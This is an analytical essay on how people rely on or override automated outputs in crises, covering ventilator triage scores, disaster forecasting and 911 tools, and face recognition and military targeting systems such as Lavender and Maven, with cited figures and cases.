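The case for a binding rule is strongest when there are too many decisions for people to make well. On the worst day of the New York simulation, a committee would have had to take ventilators from 29 of about 60 blue patients. At 15 minutes per patient, reviewing all 60 would take 15 hours and keep the committee's doctors away from the wards. Walsh and colleagues add that an objective score may spare clinicians some of the guilt of choosing. The Center for HIV Law and Policy's *Ethical principles for care rationing in NYS* argues that clear criteria also protect staff from unfair lawsuits.

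Consistency also has value. The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law wanted every hospital in the state to follow the same rules so that a patient's chances wouldn't depend on where the ambulance went. In England, teachers meant well, but their judgments varied widely when each applied their own standard.

But a consistent rule also repeats its mistakes everywhere, so a badly chosen 120-hour test harms everyone who recovers slowly, not just one tired doctor's patient. The score also leaves out things a doctor at the bedside knows, such as when a "normal" brain score means only that the patient was sedated and couldn't be assessed. Disability groups objected to what the rules included. Disability Rights New York filed a federal complaint about the guideline in April 2020, and the New York Civil Liberties Union (2020) wrote to the government about it. According to the Task Force, people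 who always use a ventilator could start with 4 points for their lungs, which leaves them 3 for whatever brought them to hospital. Han and Koch acknowledge that such patients might avoid hospital for fear of losing their ventilator.

It doesn't follow that doctors should have had full discretion. The Task Force feared that discretion would allow prejudice to influence whose life was judged worth saving, a serious worry for disabled patients in particular. Neither ventilator simulation included doctors choosing for themselves, so there is no evidence that they would have done better than the score.

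When a rule is written down, other people can find its faults and correct them for everybody at once. Ofqual's formula lasted four days after the results came out, but the PATTERN threshold took a year to change, and any correction comes too late for a patient who has lost a ventilator. Testing beforehand is therefore far more important for rules whose faults can't be corrected in time. The Task Force knew of studies from the 2009 flu pandemic suggesting that SOFA might not predict well for individual patients, but it kept the score pending a better one. Hospitals already had years of records from ventilated patients that could have been used to test the reassessment rules, but Walsh and colleagues note that the guideline was still unvalidated when the pandemic reached New York.

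## Forecasts, damage maps and emergency-call tools in disasters

In a hurricane or flood, an AI output usually passes through several people before anyone acts on it, and most of them have other information, whereas a triage officer applying New York's ventilator rules would have had little more than a score. A model's storm track, for example, goes to a forecaster, whose forecast goes to a county official, who decides whether to order an evacuation. The output's influence on the decision depends on how much time these people have and what they can check it against.

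| Output | Who decides | Rough time available | What else they have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane or flood forecast | Forecasters, then local officials | Days | Other models, aircraft or river measurements, local knowledge |
| Smoke alert from a camera | Fire dispatchers | Minutes | The camera picture, 911 calls |
| Prompt during an emergency call | The call-taker | Seconds to minutes | The caller's voice and answers |
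| Draft of a public warning | An emergency manager | Minutes to hours | Official forecasts, field reports |
| Damage map | Rescue teams, aid organisations | Hours to weeks | Calls for help, drone pictures, visits |

Little of the research on these tools comes from real disasters. In *Can AI Replace Human Stakeholders in Emergency Management?*, Shams reviewed 27 articles and reports and found that the technical studies were mostly conceptual or experimental. Few examined what happens when several disasters strike at once or communications fail. The review was small and unsystematic, but a larger European review does not contradict its findings.

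SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), which a group of scientists wrote for the European Commission, concludes that AI does best at standardised, data-heavy tasks in frequent disasters such as floods and wildfires, and worse in new situations and where someone has to make a moral trade-off. The group declined to rate how mature the tools are, because a system that forecasts floods well in one river basin may fail in another. It adds that weather forecasts can be checked objectively against what happens, while predictions about human behaviour or vulnerability are much harder to check. That is partly why there are good figures on how accurate hurricane models are but almost none on how officials use them.

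### Forecasts and evacuations

Google's Matias and Brandt (2026) say in *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience* that the company's WeatherNext models predict cyclones three days ahead as accurately as earlier models did two days ahead. A preliminary comparison from outside Google, made by the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy after the 2025 Atlantic season, also favored the company's forecasts. He put the average five-day error in a storm's position at about 165 nautical miles for Google DeepMind's model and about 360 for the US government's main global model.

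Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center publish their reasoning, so readers can sometimes see how they used an AI forecast. In October 2025, while Melissa was still a tropical storm south of Haiti, the forecaster Philippe Papin predicted that it would become a category 4 hurricane. He noted that the storm reached category 5 in roughly 40 of the 50 runs of Google DeepMind's model, but wrote that he wasn't ready to forecast that yet because the storm's path was uncertain. Melissa reached category 5 and struck Jamaica on 28 October.

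Papin clearly gave the model a lot of weight but didn't copy its forecast, which turned out to be more accurate than his. His note is unusually useful because it records the model's output, his decision and the reason for the difference. It doesn't record what he would have forecast without the model, so nobody can calculate a weight of advice. Nor does anyone know how much Jamaica's evacuation decisions depended on the model, because officials were working from forecasts that combined many sources.

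An AI forecast probably has more influence where there is nothing to compare it with. Matias and Brandt say that Google forecasts river floods up to seven days ahead in around 150 countries, including places without water gauges. An official in such a place may have only the forecast and a view of the river. If the forecast predicts a flood while the river still looks normal, the official has to decide whether to trust it without a second measurement. The company's headline figures measure reach, with over two billion people covered by the flood forecasts and crisis information shown over 10 million times a day in 2025. They don't measure how often officials ordered an evacuation, or decided against one, because of a forecast.

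### Spotting fires and sending crews

California's fire agency, Cal Fire, uses software that checks pictures from more than a thousand cameras for smoke. Staff look at the picture before sending a crew. The agency told the New York Times that in the first two months of a 2023 pilot, the software found 77 fires before anyone called 911. That figure doesn't count false alarms or missed fires, so it measures usefulness better than accuracy.

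A false alarm takes a dispatcher a few seconds to deal with. A missed fire matters more if staff have come to treat a screen without alerts as proof that nothing is burning, which would be an error of omission. Hou and colleagues cite research in which people monitoring an automated system noticed its failures more slowly than people doing the task themselves. Members of the public still phone in fires, which limits the harm from missed detections by day and near towns, but less so at night in a remote forest.

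Jason Fallon, an intelligence chief at the US Wildland Fire Service, says in *AI's growing role in wildfire response* (Falconer, 2026) that AI is now ingrained in fire monitoring and detection nationally, and that fire officials remain "in control of directing the strategy and action". He is describing how the service is meant to work, and the article gives no figures on how often officials reject an AI output.

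When there are more fires than crews, officials face the harder decision of where to send the crews. Falconer describes research by Léonard Boussioux and colleagues on a system that predicts how several fires would develop over two weeks under different levels of firefighting, then calculates how to assign crews. The system is still a research project. If an agency adopts something like it, officials will find its advice much harder to check than a smoke alert, which a dispatcher can check by looking at a picture. They will have no similarly direct way to see whether moving a crew from one fire to another will save more homes next week.

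Officials would still have information that the system lacked. Fallon gives the example of a road whose residents have no cars and need help to evacuate. According to Falconer, the US Government Accountability Office also warns that limited data on rare events can hinder AI forecasts of extreme wildfires. Agencies are most likely to run short of crews during these fires, so officials would have the strongest reason to use the system when it was least reliable.

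### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

The best evidence on whether call-takers follow a machine's alerts is a randomised trial by Stig Nikolaj Blomberg and colleagues, published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2021. In 2018 and 2019, software from the Danish company Corti analysed calls to Copenhagen's emergency medical service for signs of cardiac arrest. Each time it found them, a computer randomly determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert.

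| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the software flagged | 2,581 | 2,661 |
| Confirmed cardiac arrests among them | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Arrests the dispatcher didn't recognise | 22 | 32 |

The difference in recognition could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). Dispatchers who saw the alerts missed 22 of 318 arrests. At the hidden-alert group's miss rate, they would have missed about 30, so the alerts helped them recognize about eight more arrests, if they helped at all.

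Dispatchers clearly weren't acting on every alert, because the software had flagged all 22 cardiac arrests that they missed. If they had treated every alert as a cardiac arrest, they would have recognised all 318, but they would also have treated 2,263 other calls as cardiac arrests. About seven out of eight alerts were false alarms, so it was reasonable to discount them, even though doing so probably delayed help for some patients.

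Dispatchers in the trial already recognised nine out of ten of these arrests unaided, which left little room for improvement. The trial also ended before the pandemic and ran mostly on normal shifts, so it can't show what a dispatcher with ten calls waiting would do.

### Seattle's prompts to send callers elsewhere

Seattle's Fire Department uses Corti's software to help divert 911 calls about patients who seem to have minor problems. Beekman (2026), in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, reports that the software has analysed all of the department's 911 medical calls as they happen since December 2023. When it detects such a patient, a pop-up suggests transferring the call to a nurse line in Texas. The nurses can give advice, arrange a virtual appointment, send a car to take the patient to a clinic or order an ambulance.

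Following a wrong prompt in Seattle can delay help that a patient needs, whereas following a false alert in Copenhagen would have sent help unnecessarily. The nurse line also saves the department work. Fire Chief Harold Scoggins, quoted in KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026), linked it to a "rapidly rising call load" and a limited number of vehicles. If short-staffed organisations tend to accept outputs that save work, as the hospitals' experience with alerts suggested, Seattle's dispatchers should be more inclined to follow the prompts than Copenhagen's were to follow the alerts.

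The prompts seem to have had some effect. Transfers to the nurse line rose by 32% (the department corrected the 50% given in a Corti press release). Even if the prompts caused the whole rise, they added a net 32 of every 132 transfers, or about a quarter. Dispatchers may also have used the nurse line more because they had got used to it.

The department's medical director, Michael Sayre, had hoped that the prompts would lead dispatchers to use the nurse line at similar rates, but that didn't happen. The same software analyses everyone's calls, so the rates should have moved closer together if dispatchers had simply followed its suggestions. This is decent evidence that dispatchers were still making the decisions. The department says they are, and that they face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. Sayre still called the system validated and said that the next step was to turn it on for more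 serious calls.

Seattle's records of ambulance waits can't be used to measure how often dispatchers follow a wrong prompt to transfer a patient to the nurse line. In 2022 the city exempted ambulances ordered by the nurse line from its arrival-time standards and stopped tracking them, according to Beekman (2026), in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*. That year Pamela Hogan, 71, waited more than 10 hours for an ambulance after a transfer. She died without receiving care, according to a lawsuit by her estate that the ambulance contractor has since settled. The live prompts began over a year later, so they played no part in her case. But if a dispatcher wrongly transfers a patient today because of a prompt, that patient could wait just as long without appearing in the city's figures. The department had no outcome figures to share in May 2026. In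 September, officials said that the University of Washington was evaluating the program.

A technology officer in Seattle's city government warned the department in 2019 that using AI on medical calls risked treating some callers unfairly, according to the Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). Her memo covered bias by accent, disability and race, according to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026). She recommended ways to reduce the risk, including a plan for telling the public, but the department apparently acted on almost none of them. Its *2023 annual report* covered the launch in half a sentence, about "an AI component" that would route calls more quickly.

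A human check may not remove some risks, such as errors caused by accents. If the software misinterprets a caller, it may produce a wrong prompt, and a dispatcher who is also struggling to understand the caller is less likely to notice the error. Nobody has published evidence on whether this happens in Seattle, though the experts in FireRescue1's report want the department to suspend the system until there is a public evaluation.

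### When software answers the phone

OPCD, the district that runs the 911 centre in New Orleans, explains in *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* that an AI agent answers a call only if every operator is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a car crash already reported. The agent then asks whether the caller is reporting that crash.

The reason is that one crash produces 20 or more calls, the district's director, Karl Fasold, says in Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls*. Someone reporting a heart attack has to wait behind all of them. Without the software, the next caller in that queue would often just hear the phone ring, so this is a better use of AI than it may first sound. OPCD says that it has used the tool for two years and that calls that don't fit the conditions go to a human by default.

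This is an unusually clear example of a system whose role changes with the workload. Software answers a call about the crash only when no operator is free, and the switch requires no change to the program and no decision by a manager that day. The managers decided in advance, much as YouTube's did when they let classifiers remove videos, but they kept the category of calls very narrow.

Accounts differ on when callers reach the AI agent. Government Technology describes callers near a crash as going "immediately" to it, without mentioning busy operators. If that were right, the software would be the normal first point of contact for those callers, not just a backup. The district's account is more specific and more recent, so it is probably the better guide to current practice. Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026) describes how the district had to reassure the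 public after a newspaper wrote that AI would answer the city's 911 calls instead of a person.

A circle with a radius of 200 metres covers about 0.13 square kilometres, which in a city can easily include hundreds of homes. The callers most at risk are people inside that circle who have a different emergency, or who have seen a second crash and think the question is about that one. Unlike the number of calls handled, a log of how many of these callers hung up or reached an operator late would show whether the rule is safe.

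Elsewhere, AI mostly answers non-emergency lines. CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* reports that Lake County's system took more than 35,000 calls within months, during a severe staff shortage. Carey (2026) reports in *Survey* that 42% of US 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. The share that rely on it is presumably much lower, since the figure includes centres that are only evaluating it. The 740 professionals surveyed favoured starting with transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

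### Warnings from chatbots and phones

In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias came ashore on the Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager in Alabama used a chatbot to make a graphic showing where a "sting jet" of violent wind might hit, and published it even though it was inaccurate. Bittle (2026) reports this in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, citing Laura Myers of the University of Alabama, who had received a call about it from a meteorologist.

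The manager had the authority to reject the graphic and probably looked at it before publishing, but he seems to have lacked the meteorological knowledge to see what was wrong. Official forecasts were available, whereas for an ungauged river there is no other information. Nobody has reported whether residents changed their plans because of the graphic, or whether he would have published a similar warning without the chatbot.

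Bittle reports that most emergency agencies don't permit staff to use generative AI, but that Myers and most other experts believe its use is already widespread. Its appeal is understandable, since many emergency managers write warnings full of jargon that the public can't follow. But staff who use a banned tool have a good reason not to mention it, so the agency has no record of which warnings it helped write. A ban may therefore hide the practice without stopping it. The Alabama case came to light because an outsider happened to recognise the mistake.

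Earthquake warnings have to go out too quickly for anyone to check them first. Google's phone-based system detects the first, weaker waves through the motion sensors in Android phones, estimates the size of the earthquake and sends alerts within seconds. It runs automatically at all times, not just in a crisis. On 6 February 2023 it badly underestimated the magnitude 7.8 earthquake in Turkey, the first of two large ones that day. The BBC reported in 2025 that Google had sent its strongest alert to only 469 phones, although about 10 million people could have had up to 35 seconds' warning. Google has since changed the algorithm. Because no human reviewer could have caught the error in time, the only useful check would have been to test the system on large earthquakes beforehand.

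### Damage maps after storms and earthquakes

After a disaster, software can compare satellite pictures and mark which buildings look damaged. When an earthquake struck Myanmar in March 2025, Microsoft's AI for Good Lab analysed images of Mandalay once the clouds had cleared. It found 515 buildings with 80% to 100% damage and 1,524 with 20% to 80%. Microsoft told aid groups to treat the map as a preliminary guide and verify it on the ground. No one appears to have recorded which search teams used the map or whether it changed where they went.

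Caleb Robinson and colleagues at Microsoft measured the accuracy of a damage map for a smaller disaster, the tornado that hit Rolling Fork, Mississippi, in March 2023. Working with the American Red Cross, they mapped the damage in under two hours per satellite picture, and later compared the map with data collected on the ground. The map showed 80% of the damaged buildings, and 86% of the buildings it marked as damaged really were. So for every 100 damaged buildings, it missed 20 and wrongly marked about 13 undamaged ones. That is accurate enough for choosing which neighbourhood to visit first, but not for telling a family that their house is undamaged.

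Part of the problem with damage maps is the pictures they are made from. *Now You See It, Now You Don't* (Thomas Manzini and colleagues, 2025) compared damage labels from satellite and drone pictures of the same 15,814 buildings after Hurricanes Harvey, Michael and Ian. The labels disagreed for 29% of buildings, and the satellite labels showed at least 20% less damage. Developers often train and test their models on satellite labels, so a model could have perfect published accuracy and still miss damage that a drone would have shown.

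Rescue teams can correct a damage map when they arrive, but an aid programme that uses one to choose recipients may never visit the places the map leaves out. After Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, GiveDirectly, the charity that worked on Togo's payments, offered $1,000 each to nearly 1,000 households. The Associated Press reported that a Google tool identified areas with heavy damage and many poor residents, and that people there received the offer through an app for managing food benefits. An eligible family could have received no offer if the map had been different, which makes this a clear case of a tool's output determining who gets disaster relief.

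Choosing whole areas makes the method less sensitive to individual mistakes, because a badly hit district still qualifies if the software wrongly marks a few of its houses. Errors matter when they affect a whole neighbourhood in the same way. After a flood, for example, whole streets of houses may have a metre of water inside but look undamaged from above because their roofs are intact.

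## Face recognition and targeting systems in unrest and war

A damage map that misses a flooded street leaves out people who needed help. A false match in a police search can put an innocent person in jail, and a wrong target in a war can kill everyone in a building. In both policing and war, a person is supposed to check the system's output before anyone acts on it. During riots and wars, the number of outputs grows much faster than the number of people checking them.

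### How a face search works

An investigator starts with a probe image, such as a frame from a security camera. Software turns the face into a list of numbers, compares it with the list for every photograph in a database and gives each pair a similarity score. Some systems then give the investigator every candidate whose score passes a threshold. Others give the 20 or so candidates with the highest scores, even if the person in the probe image isn't in the database.

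A similarity score is not the probability that two photographs show the same person. Developers use different scales, so 80 out of 100 can be a strict threshold in one product and a loose one in another. The more useful figure is the false match rate, which is how often photographs of two different people pass the threshold. Because a search repeats the comparison for everyone in the database, a tiny rate can still produce many false matches:

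average false matches per search = people in the database × false match rate

Suppose police run 100 searches, and the culprit is in the database for half of them. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches but misses a few more culprits.

| People in database | False match rate | False matches in 100 searches | Culprits found | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 45 | 4% |
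| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 10 | 40 | 80% |
| 200 million | 1 in 10 million | 2,000 | 40 | 2% |

The threshold in the second row works well for a database of a million people but badly for one of 200 million. Even if the larger database contained every culprit, only 80 of 2,080 matches would be right. Looking only at the top candidate helps when the culprit is in the database, but when he isn't, the top candidate is always innocent.

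These figures are invented, and real rates vary with the software, the picture quality and the people in the picture. Patrick Grother and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported in 2019 that false match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100.

For these reasons, police rules usually treat a match as a lead. Detectives can use it to decide whom to investigate, but they need other evidence before making an arrest. The ACLU, a US civil liberties group that generally opposes the technology, accepts that American police widely recognise the need for such care.

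The other evidence also has to come from something besides the person's face. The software has picked, out of a million people, the ones who look most like the suspect, so a detective who compares the two pictures or a witness who sees the candidate's photograph will probably notice the same resemblance. Phone records, an alibi or DNA can show that the match is wrong because they don't depend on what anyone looks like.

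### How police treat matches in ordinary times

American police often break this rule when there is no emergency. In January 2025, The Washington Post published an investigation based partly on records from 40 agencies whose face searches had led to arrests. The records of 17 were too vague to show whether officers had sought other evidence. Of the remaining 23, nearly two-thirds had arrested people on a match alone, which Fortune (2025) reports as 15 departments in 12 states. The share among all 40 could therefore be anywhere from 38% to 80%. These figures count every department that did this at least once, so they don't measure what share of arrests lacked other evidence.

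In most of these cases, Fortune adds, police also failed to collect basic information such as alibis and ignored evidence that contradicted the match. Some departments told the Post that officers could judge for themselves whether two photographs showed the same person, the weak kind of check described above. In Florence, Kentucky, police arrested people in four cases without independent corroboration. One of them pleaded guilty, so an uncorroborated match can be correct.

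The ACLU describes a serious face recognition failure in a fraud investigation that involved no emergency. Someone made fraudulent withdrawals at Maryland banks in December 2019 and January 2020. After a false match, police obtained warrants for a Ms. Williams without telling the court that they had relied on the match. In June 2021, guards at a military base in Oklahoma found the warrants while she was accompanying her daughter on a food delivery, and she spent six months in jail.

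When police arrest someone after a riot based only on a face recognition match, that doesn't show that the riot changed their behaviour, because they may have been making such arrests already.

### Arrests after the Delhi riots

The riots in north-east Delhi in February 2020 killed 53 people, most of them Muslims. Police opened 758 cases and arrested more than 2,000 people, according to the BBC's *Five years since deadly Delhi riots, many police cases are falling apart*. In March, Home Minister Amit Shah unexpectedly told parliament that the government had used face recognition to find the rioters (Nachiappan, 2020, *AI and Facial Recognition in India*).

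In July 2022, the Delhi Police said they treat a facial recognition match above 80% similarity as positive, and one below 80% as a false positive that needs "corroborative evidence", according to The Hindu's *Delhi Police's use of facial recognition technology*. They were replying to a freedom-of-information request from the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights group, and gave no reason for choosing 80%. On this account, a match above 80% needs no corroboration, whereas treating every match as a lead would require it.

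Journalists have often misread the 80% threshold. Biometric Update's *Indian police using 80 percent facial recognition confidence threshold* notes that *The Economic Times* took it for the system's accuracy. An explanation in National Herald's *Delhi police's 80% match of facial recognition to catch accused* correctly separates similarity from accuracy but derives a 20% margin of error, which doesn't follow from the threshold. People outside the force can't calculate the error rate without knowing the software's false match rate and the size of the database.

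The reply came more than two years after the riots and described the force's general practice. It is good evidence that the force had a lax rule, but not that the riots caused it.

Face recognition seems to have identified only a small minority of those arrested. In February 2021, when police had arrested about 1,800 people, Delhi's police commissioner put the number at 137, or roughly 8%. But The Wire's *As AI Took Over Policing in Delhi, Who Bore the Brunt?* (2025), an investigation with the Pulitzer Center, found that police had arrested some people solely because of a match. One was a man it calls Ali, who was arrested in March 2020 and then spent years in jail without a trial. The officer investigating the murder of Ratan Lal, a policeman, told The Wire that face recognition and video-enhancement software had identified all the accused.

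A prosecutor in that case told the Delhi high court that using the enhancement software was "sufficient to establish" who the correct person was. Enhancement can make a blurred face clearer, but somebody still has to work out whose face it is. Even a correct identification shows only that a person was in the street during the riot, and many of the people in those streets lived there. Police also need evidence of what the person did.

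Most of the decided cases ended without a conviction. The BBC examined 126 of them and found that more than 80% had ended in acquittal or discharge and 20 in conviction. Hindutva Watch, an advocacy site, quotes a police reply from March 2026 that gives similar figures, with 386 people acquitted in 109 cases and 51 convicted in 22.

The BBC attributes many of these acquittals to witnesses who changed their accounts or didn't support the prosecution, and nobody has published separate results for the people whom face recognition identified, so the acquittals can't be assumed to be false matches. In April 2026, Rediff's *Delhi Riots* (2026) reported that a court had acquitted ten people partly because the judge couldn't recognise them in the prosecution's video. It doesn't mention a face search. A senior officer told ThePrint that police had screened over 900 video clips and that the investigation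 had been meticulous and impartial. Police sources said the force had appealed against some of the acquittals.

Still, the courts' scepticism came too late for anyone who had already spent years in jail. If police would not have arrested Ali without the software's match, he went to jail because of it, whatever a judge eventually decides about his guilt.

### British police after the August 2024 riots

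Rioting spread across Britain in the summer of 2024 after a 17-year-old killed three girls in Southport. The National Police Chiefs' Council announced 741 arrests that August and said forces had identified hundreds more suspects "thanks to technology like facial recognition". During the riots the prime minister called for wider use of facial recognition, according to Context's *UK government to expand facial ID to fight rioters*.

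The council later gave a much smaller figure. The Stack reports that retrospective face searches (searches of recorded footage) had identified 127 of more than 1,700 people arrested, or at most 7.5%. Anyone who relied on the earlier statement would have greatly overestimated how many arrests depended on a face match, although the two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because "technology like" could cover many things.

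The police also had footage from body-worn cameras, doorbells, drones and helicopters, according to Biometric Update. A longer recording can show a suspect's clothes and companions, which detectives can check, but more pictures of the same face don't provide independent evidence of identity. The figure of 127 counts only successes, so the override rate can't be calculated without knowing how many candidates the searches produced and how many of those the detectives rejected. The Metropolitan Police told Biometric Update that they could search for faces even when offenders wore masks, but a covered face gives the software less to compare, which probably leads to more errors.

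### Live alerts in New Orleans

A live face recognition system searches continuously. Project NOLA, a private non-profit in New Orleans, compared faces in the street with a watch list and sent possible matches to officers' phones. NPR (2025) calls New Orleans the first American city known to have such a system.

Scanning crowds, like searching large databases, produces false matches because the system makes so many comparisons. If cameras capture 50,000 faces a day and the system compares each one with a watch list of 250 people, it makes 12.5 million comparisons. At a false match rate of one in a million, that produces 12 or 13 false alerts a day. An officer who gets an alert has only until the person walks away to decide whether to stop them.

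On 1 January 2025, an attacker drove a truck into the crowd on Bourbon Street. Bryan Lagarde, the founder of Project NOLA, told CNN that a police officer at the scene phoned the organization. Its cameras later helped retrace the attacker's planning, according to Biometric Update. By then investigators knew whom they were looking for, so a false match was much less likely to lead to a wrongful arrest.

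Police had been using the live alerts since early 2023, well before the attack, according to Newser. Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city* (2025) reports that they paused the alerts in April 2025, three months after the attack, amid questions from The Washington Post about whether the alerts were legal. A jail escape that spring revived the argument for the alerts, but a councillor withdrew the ordinance that would have widened police use, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). In this case, press scrutiny had a more visible effect on the use of the system than a terrorist attack did.

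### Mobile Fortify

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people they meet. The app can search more than 200 million images, according to Straight Arrow News' *Facial recognition app gives ICE access to 200 million images*. According to a government privacy document summarised by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the agent photographs a person, and the app sends the picture to a matching service run by Customs and Border Protection (CBP). If there is no match, the agent can scan the person's fingerprints with the phone. A false face match could therefore end the search before a fingerprint scan that might have exposed the error.

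Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told him that an apparent match in the face recognition app they use is a "definitive" determination of a person's status. According to Common Dreams, he added that an officer "may ignore evidence of American citizenship", including a birth certificate. Thompson's account is second-hand, and he has introduced a bill to restrict the app. The ACLU qualifies its own criticism with "If true".

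If he is right, a match now counts as more than a lead. A coalition letter published by EPIC (2025), a privacy group, says its signatories know of no other US law enforcement agency with such a policy. CBP, which developed the app, checks identity documents when there is a problem with a match.

404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* cites a CBP official's testimony that the app returned two different names, both wrong, for a woman detained in Oregon in 2025. One incident can't show how often the app is wrong. Because the names differed, even an agent who didn't know her real name would have had reason to doubt the results. If the agents ran the second search because they doubted the first result, they weren't treating it as definitive in her case.

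The deportation campaign is a doubtful example of crisis conditions because the government chose its pace, though agents may well have had more people to identify than they could check properly.

### What the emergencies added

None of these cases includes a comparison of the share of arrests that the same force made on a match alone before and during the surge, so they don't show whether emergencies weaken the lead-only rule. The Post's findings suggest that this share is already high in many American departments.

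Face searches can do more harm in an emergency even if police are as careful as before. Suppose one in 50 people police arrest after a face search is innocent. A force that makes 10 such arrests a month arrests an innocent person about every five months. If a riot leads to 500 such arrests, the force arrests ten innocent people within weeks, when courts and defence lawyers are also overloaded.

Mobile Fortify is the most likely case of a real change in the rule, because officials reportedly gave its matches priority over other evidence. If so, it is closer to the binding scores used in the pandemic, such as the PATTERN threshold in US prisons, than to automation bias, because an agent could doubt a match and still be allowed to act on it.

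### Israel's Lavender system

In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published Yuval Abraham's report on Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said that early in the war, the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists after checking a sample and finding that about 10% of the names were wrong. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

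Checking that a target was male would catch almost none of the errors. If 10 names in 100 are wrong and all 10 belong to men, an officer can confirm all 10 without noticing a mistake. By this account, Lavender's output came very close to determining, in practice, who became a target, although other people chose when and how to strike. Officers also said they lowered the threshold on days when they needed more targets.

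The Israeli military denied this, saying that it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The officers' accounts are detailed and broadly consistent, but anonymous. Neither side has published a log of how long analysts spent on each name and how many they rejected, which would do much to settle the dispute.

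### Maven and the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also suggests which unit should strike a target and how, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war that began on 28 February 2026, and 13,000 within a month. Hudson (2026), in the commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, cites Reuters for the claim that the Maven targeting system supported almost all of about 13,500 US strikes.

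A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but each review can take longer than that because many people can review targets at once. If a proper review takes half an hour, 1,000 reviews need 500 hours of work, which 42 people could do in 12-hour shifts. A large military has that many analysts, and it can prepare targets long before a war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time operators have for review is "exceedingly small". He may be right, but nobody has published the actual review times.

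On the first morning, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. It adds that the US said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base, but as of June had not officially admitted harming civilians.

According to an early account, the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, officials told reporters in March that the mistaken strike on a school in Iran probably reflected ordinary human error and was unlikely to have come from new technology. In another early account, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti (2026) much the same.

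Years before the Minab school strike, an analyst had noticed changes at the site, but others missed the note because the military's systems weren't connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited by The Decoder. Three sources told CNN that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

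In September, reports of an unreleased Pentagon review added Palantir's software to the causes given for the strike. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) mentions only the AI system, but the summary lists reliance on it alongside outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* attributes the findings to Bloomberg, so similar stories from that week, including Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), may all depend on one report.

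These accounts can be reconciled. Maven could have worked as designed on an out-of-date record, and staff could still have relied on it too much by assuming the record was current. That would be an error of omission, since nothing on the screen warned them. But people working from the same record without Maven might also have approved the strike. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with US strikes that killed at least 42 people at an Afghan medical facility in 2015 and 10 civilians in Afghanistan in 2021.

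Whether the software made a difference depends on what would have happened at a slower pace. With fewer targets a day, somebody might have had time to look at a recent picture of the school. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that only copies existing tasks can speed up that kind of error. The reported staff cuts also matter because they removed people whose job was to question targets.

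The Pentagon's findings could show who looked at the target, when, and with what information. Egypt Independent reports that, according to lawmakers, the reviewing officer submitted a first version in April and US Central Command has held it since. The Pentagon had not released it by 26 November.

Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. A second program could catch an outdated record if it compares the record with recent images, but it will confirm the mistake if it draws on the same old file.

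## Relaxed rules during emergencies, and what remains afterwards

Armies and police forces mostly decide for themselves when to start using an AI system, but a company that sells prediction software to hospitals often needs a regulator's permission first. In an emergency, the company can get that permission sooner and with less evidence. Doctors keep their formal authority over decisions about patients, but they know less about when the software is likely to be wrong.

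### How the US regulator relaxed its rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices and some medical software, loosened its rules in 2020. It published enforcement policies, which are promises not to object if a company skips a step the law normally requires. It also issued emergency use authorisations, which let companies distribute products that haven't passed ordinary review.

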